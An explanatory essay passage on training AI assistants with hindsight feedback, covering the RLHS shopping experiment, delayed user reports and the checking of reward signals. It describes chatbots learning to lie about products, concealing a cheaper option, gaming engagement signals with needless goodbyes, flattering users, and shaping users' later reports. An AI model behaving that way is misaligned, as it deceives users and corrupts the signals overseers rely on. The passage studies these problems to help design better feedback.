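Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying nothing is worth 0, a suitable set is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it lies, the customer buys a set believing it is suitable, so the foresight value is 1 and the hindsight value is −1. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie, while hindsight feedback punishes it.

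Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings come closer to ideal ones as evaluators see more of the consequences. If benefits in each period range from a low of L to a high of H, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before, then the consequences after period N can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (H − L) / (1 − γ)

With weekly benefits between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, the total benefit is at most 10 points. Up to 5.9 of those points are still to come after four weeks, but at most 0.04 after a year. The proof assumes that evaluators tend to choose whichever answer had the better consequences. It doesn't give them a way to tell which consequences the answer caused, which the job trainees found so hard.

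### The shopping experiment

To test the method, the researchers built an online shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The customer had one essential requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated what happened after they chose, and compared the chatbots' service in pairs. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models.

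They measured the customer's benefit much as in the television example, except that the score for a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for a suitable set when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77. After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but average benefit was higher, at 0.18.

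Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Those who had bought something could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
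| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the result, so an immediate survey would have missed the difference that this information made obvious. But participants didn't spend their own money, and the researchers told them plainly whether the product was suitable, whereas a tenant who gets half a deposit back receives no such verdict.

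Training on hindsight feedback also left room for a subtler kind of deception. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and did not mention a $770 model that also had them. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain. In this version of RLHS, evaluators learned only about the product the customer had bought, so they did not know about the cheaper one.

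### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes without corrupting the assistant, because the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't influence those mistakes. To test this, they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. The average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

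But the shop was easy to simulate, since the simulator mainly had to check whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting how a landlord will respond is much harder. If simulated landlords always gave in to legal threats, training would favour threatening letters, and simulated tenants would report being very happy with them, but real tenants might get into longer disputes.

A landlord's response also depends on the letter, so the simulator would have to take the assistant's letter as input. It would then lose the independence that the argument relies on, because the assistant could learn to write letters that work only on simulated landlords. A developer could check for this by comparing the simulator's predictions with what real landlords did, but that would require reports from real tenants.

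### Asking real people later

If enough real people reported back, a developer could train on their reports directly. The first difficulty is that the reports would arrive late. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour and can release a new version of Composer every five hours, whereas reports on deposits would be at least a month old. Jackson and colleagues find that training is harder when the data come from an older version of the model. They also expect feedback on longer coding jobs to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. A developer could train a preference model to predict delayed reports and use it to score new answers immediately, much as a surrogate index predicts late outcomes from early measures. But the assistant might then learn to exploit errors in those predictions.

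It is also hard to tell which answer helped. The tenant may have had 12 conversations about the deposit and also asked a friend. If the developer credits all 12 equally, training will reward empty praise in the third as much as a correct legal point in the seventh. Random assignment can isolate the effect of one change, for example by giving half of tenants a version of the assistant that mentions the penalty claim. By the rule of thumb used for the Penda trial, detecting an increase in full refunds from 70% to 72% would take about 8,400 tenants in each group. A trial of that size is practical for one change to an assistant, but training makes a vast number of small changes at once.

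Nonresponse can distort training as well as measurement. If tenants who lost their deposit ignore the follow-up message, the developer will train mostly on successes, and the reward will hardly fall when the advice gets worse. Composer exploited a similar gap when the company discarded its broken commands. An assistant could learn habits that make disappointed users less likely to reply, even if nobody intended it. Counting every missing reply as a failure would close this gap, but it would also penalise the assistant whenever a satisfied user was too busy to reply.

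An assistant that stays in touch with the tenant can also influence the later report. It might say that most landlords never pay, so that getting half the deposit back seems like a good result, or insist that the letter changed the landlord's mind. The high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggest this risk is real. It would help if someone other than the assistant asked the questions, and asked how much money came back before asking what the tenant thought of the help.

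Training on delayed reports also makes the privacy problems of follow-up studies harder to avoid, because the company has to keep each report linked to particular conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and warn that if a model keeps learning from its users, some might deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour. A company that only wants to compare two versions of an assistant needs just the average answer for each version.

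### Reward or check

Meta's experiment shows why it matters whether a company trains on users' reports or keeps them for testing. Han and colleagues first used their model to predict how users would respond to ten versions of the assistant, none of which Meta had trained to get more hearts. The predictions correlated closely (0.95) with the actual changes in hearts, so Meta could have used them to identify a version that users would like less. When Meta trained on the predictions, hearts increased, but so did needless goodbyes, which made a heart weaker evidence that the conversation had gone well.

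A company could instead train on scores from raters and model judges, and save users' later reports for checking those scores. Suppose the judges score version B of an assistant higher than version A, but a month later tenants who used A report recovering more money. The judges' criteria must then omit something that affects how much tenants recover. If B's letters read better but leave out the penalty claim, for example, the company can add the claim to the criteria.

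OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' clicks, and its check of the model in April 2025 also relied partly on users' clicks, which made the check too similar to the reward. A check is more likely to catch a problem with the reward if it measures something else, such as whether the user's plan worked out.

If developers hold reports back from training, the assistant can't learn from them directly. In the shopping experiment, hindsight feedback helped because the researchers trained on it. Corrections also contain information that no rater has. A developer could reasonably train on corrections and on results that are hard to fake, such as whether code still runs a week later. The developer could keep the delayed reports of a random sample of users for testing.

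Even a held-back check becomes less reliable if a company uses it to choose among many versions. If 20 versions are equally good, the one with the best reports will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, by luck. If some versions flatter users more than others, the company may also end up choosing a more flattering one, as seems to have happened when OpenAI chose its April update from a handful of candidates. Surveying new users about the chosen version would correct for the luck, but it would catch the flattery only if the company asked them what happened to the deposit as well as how much they liked the assistant.
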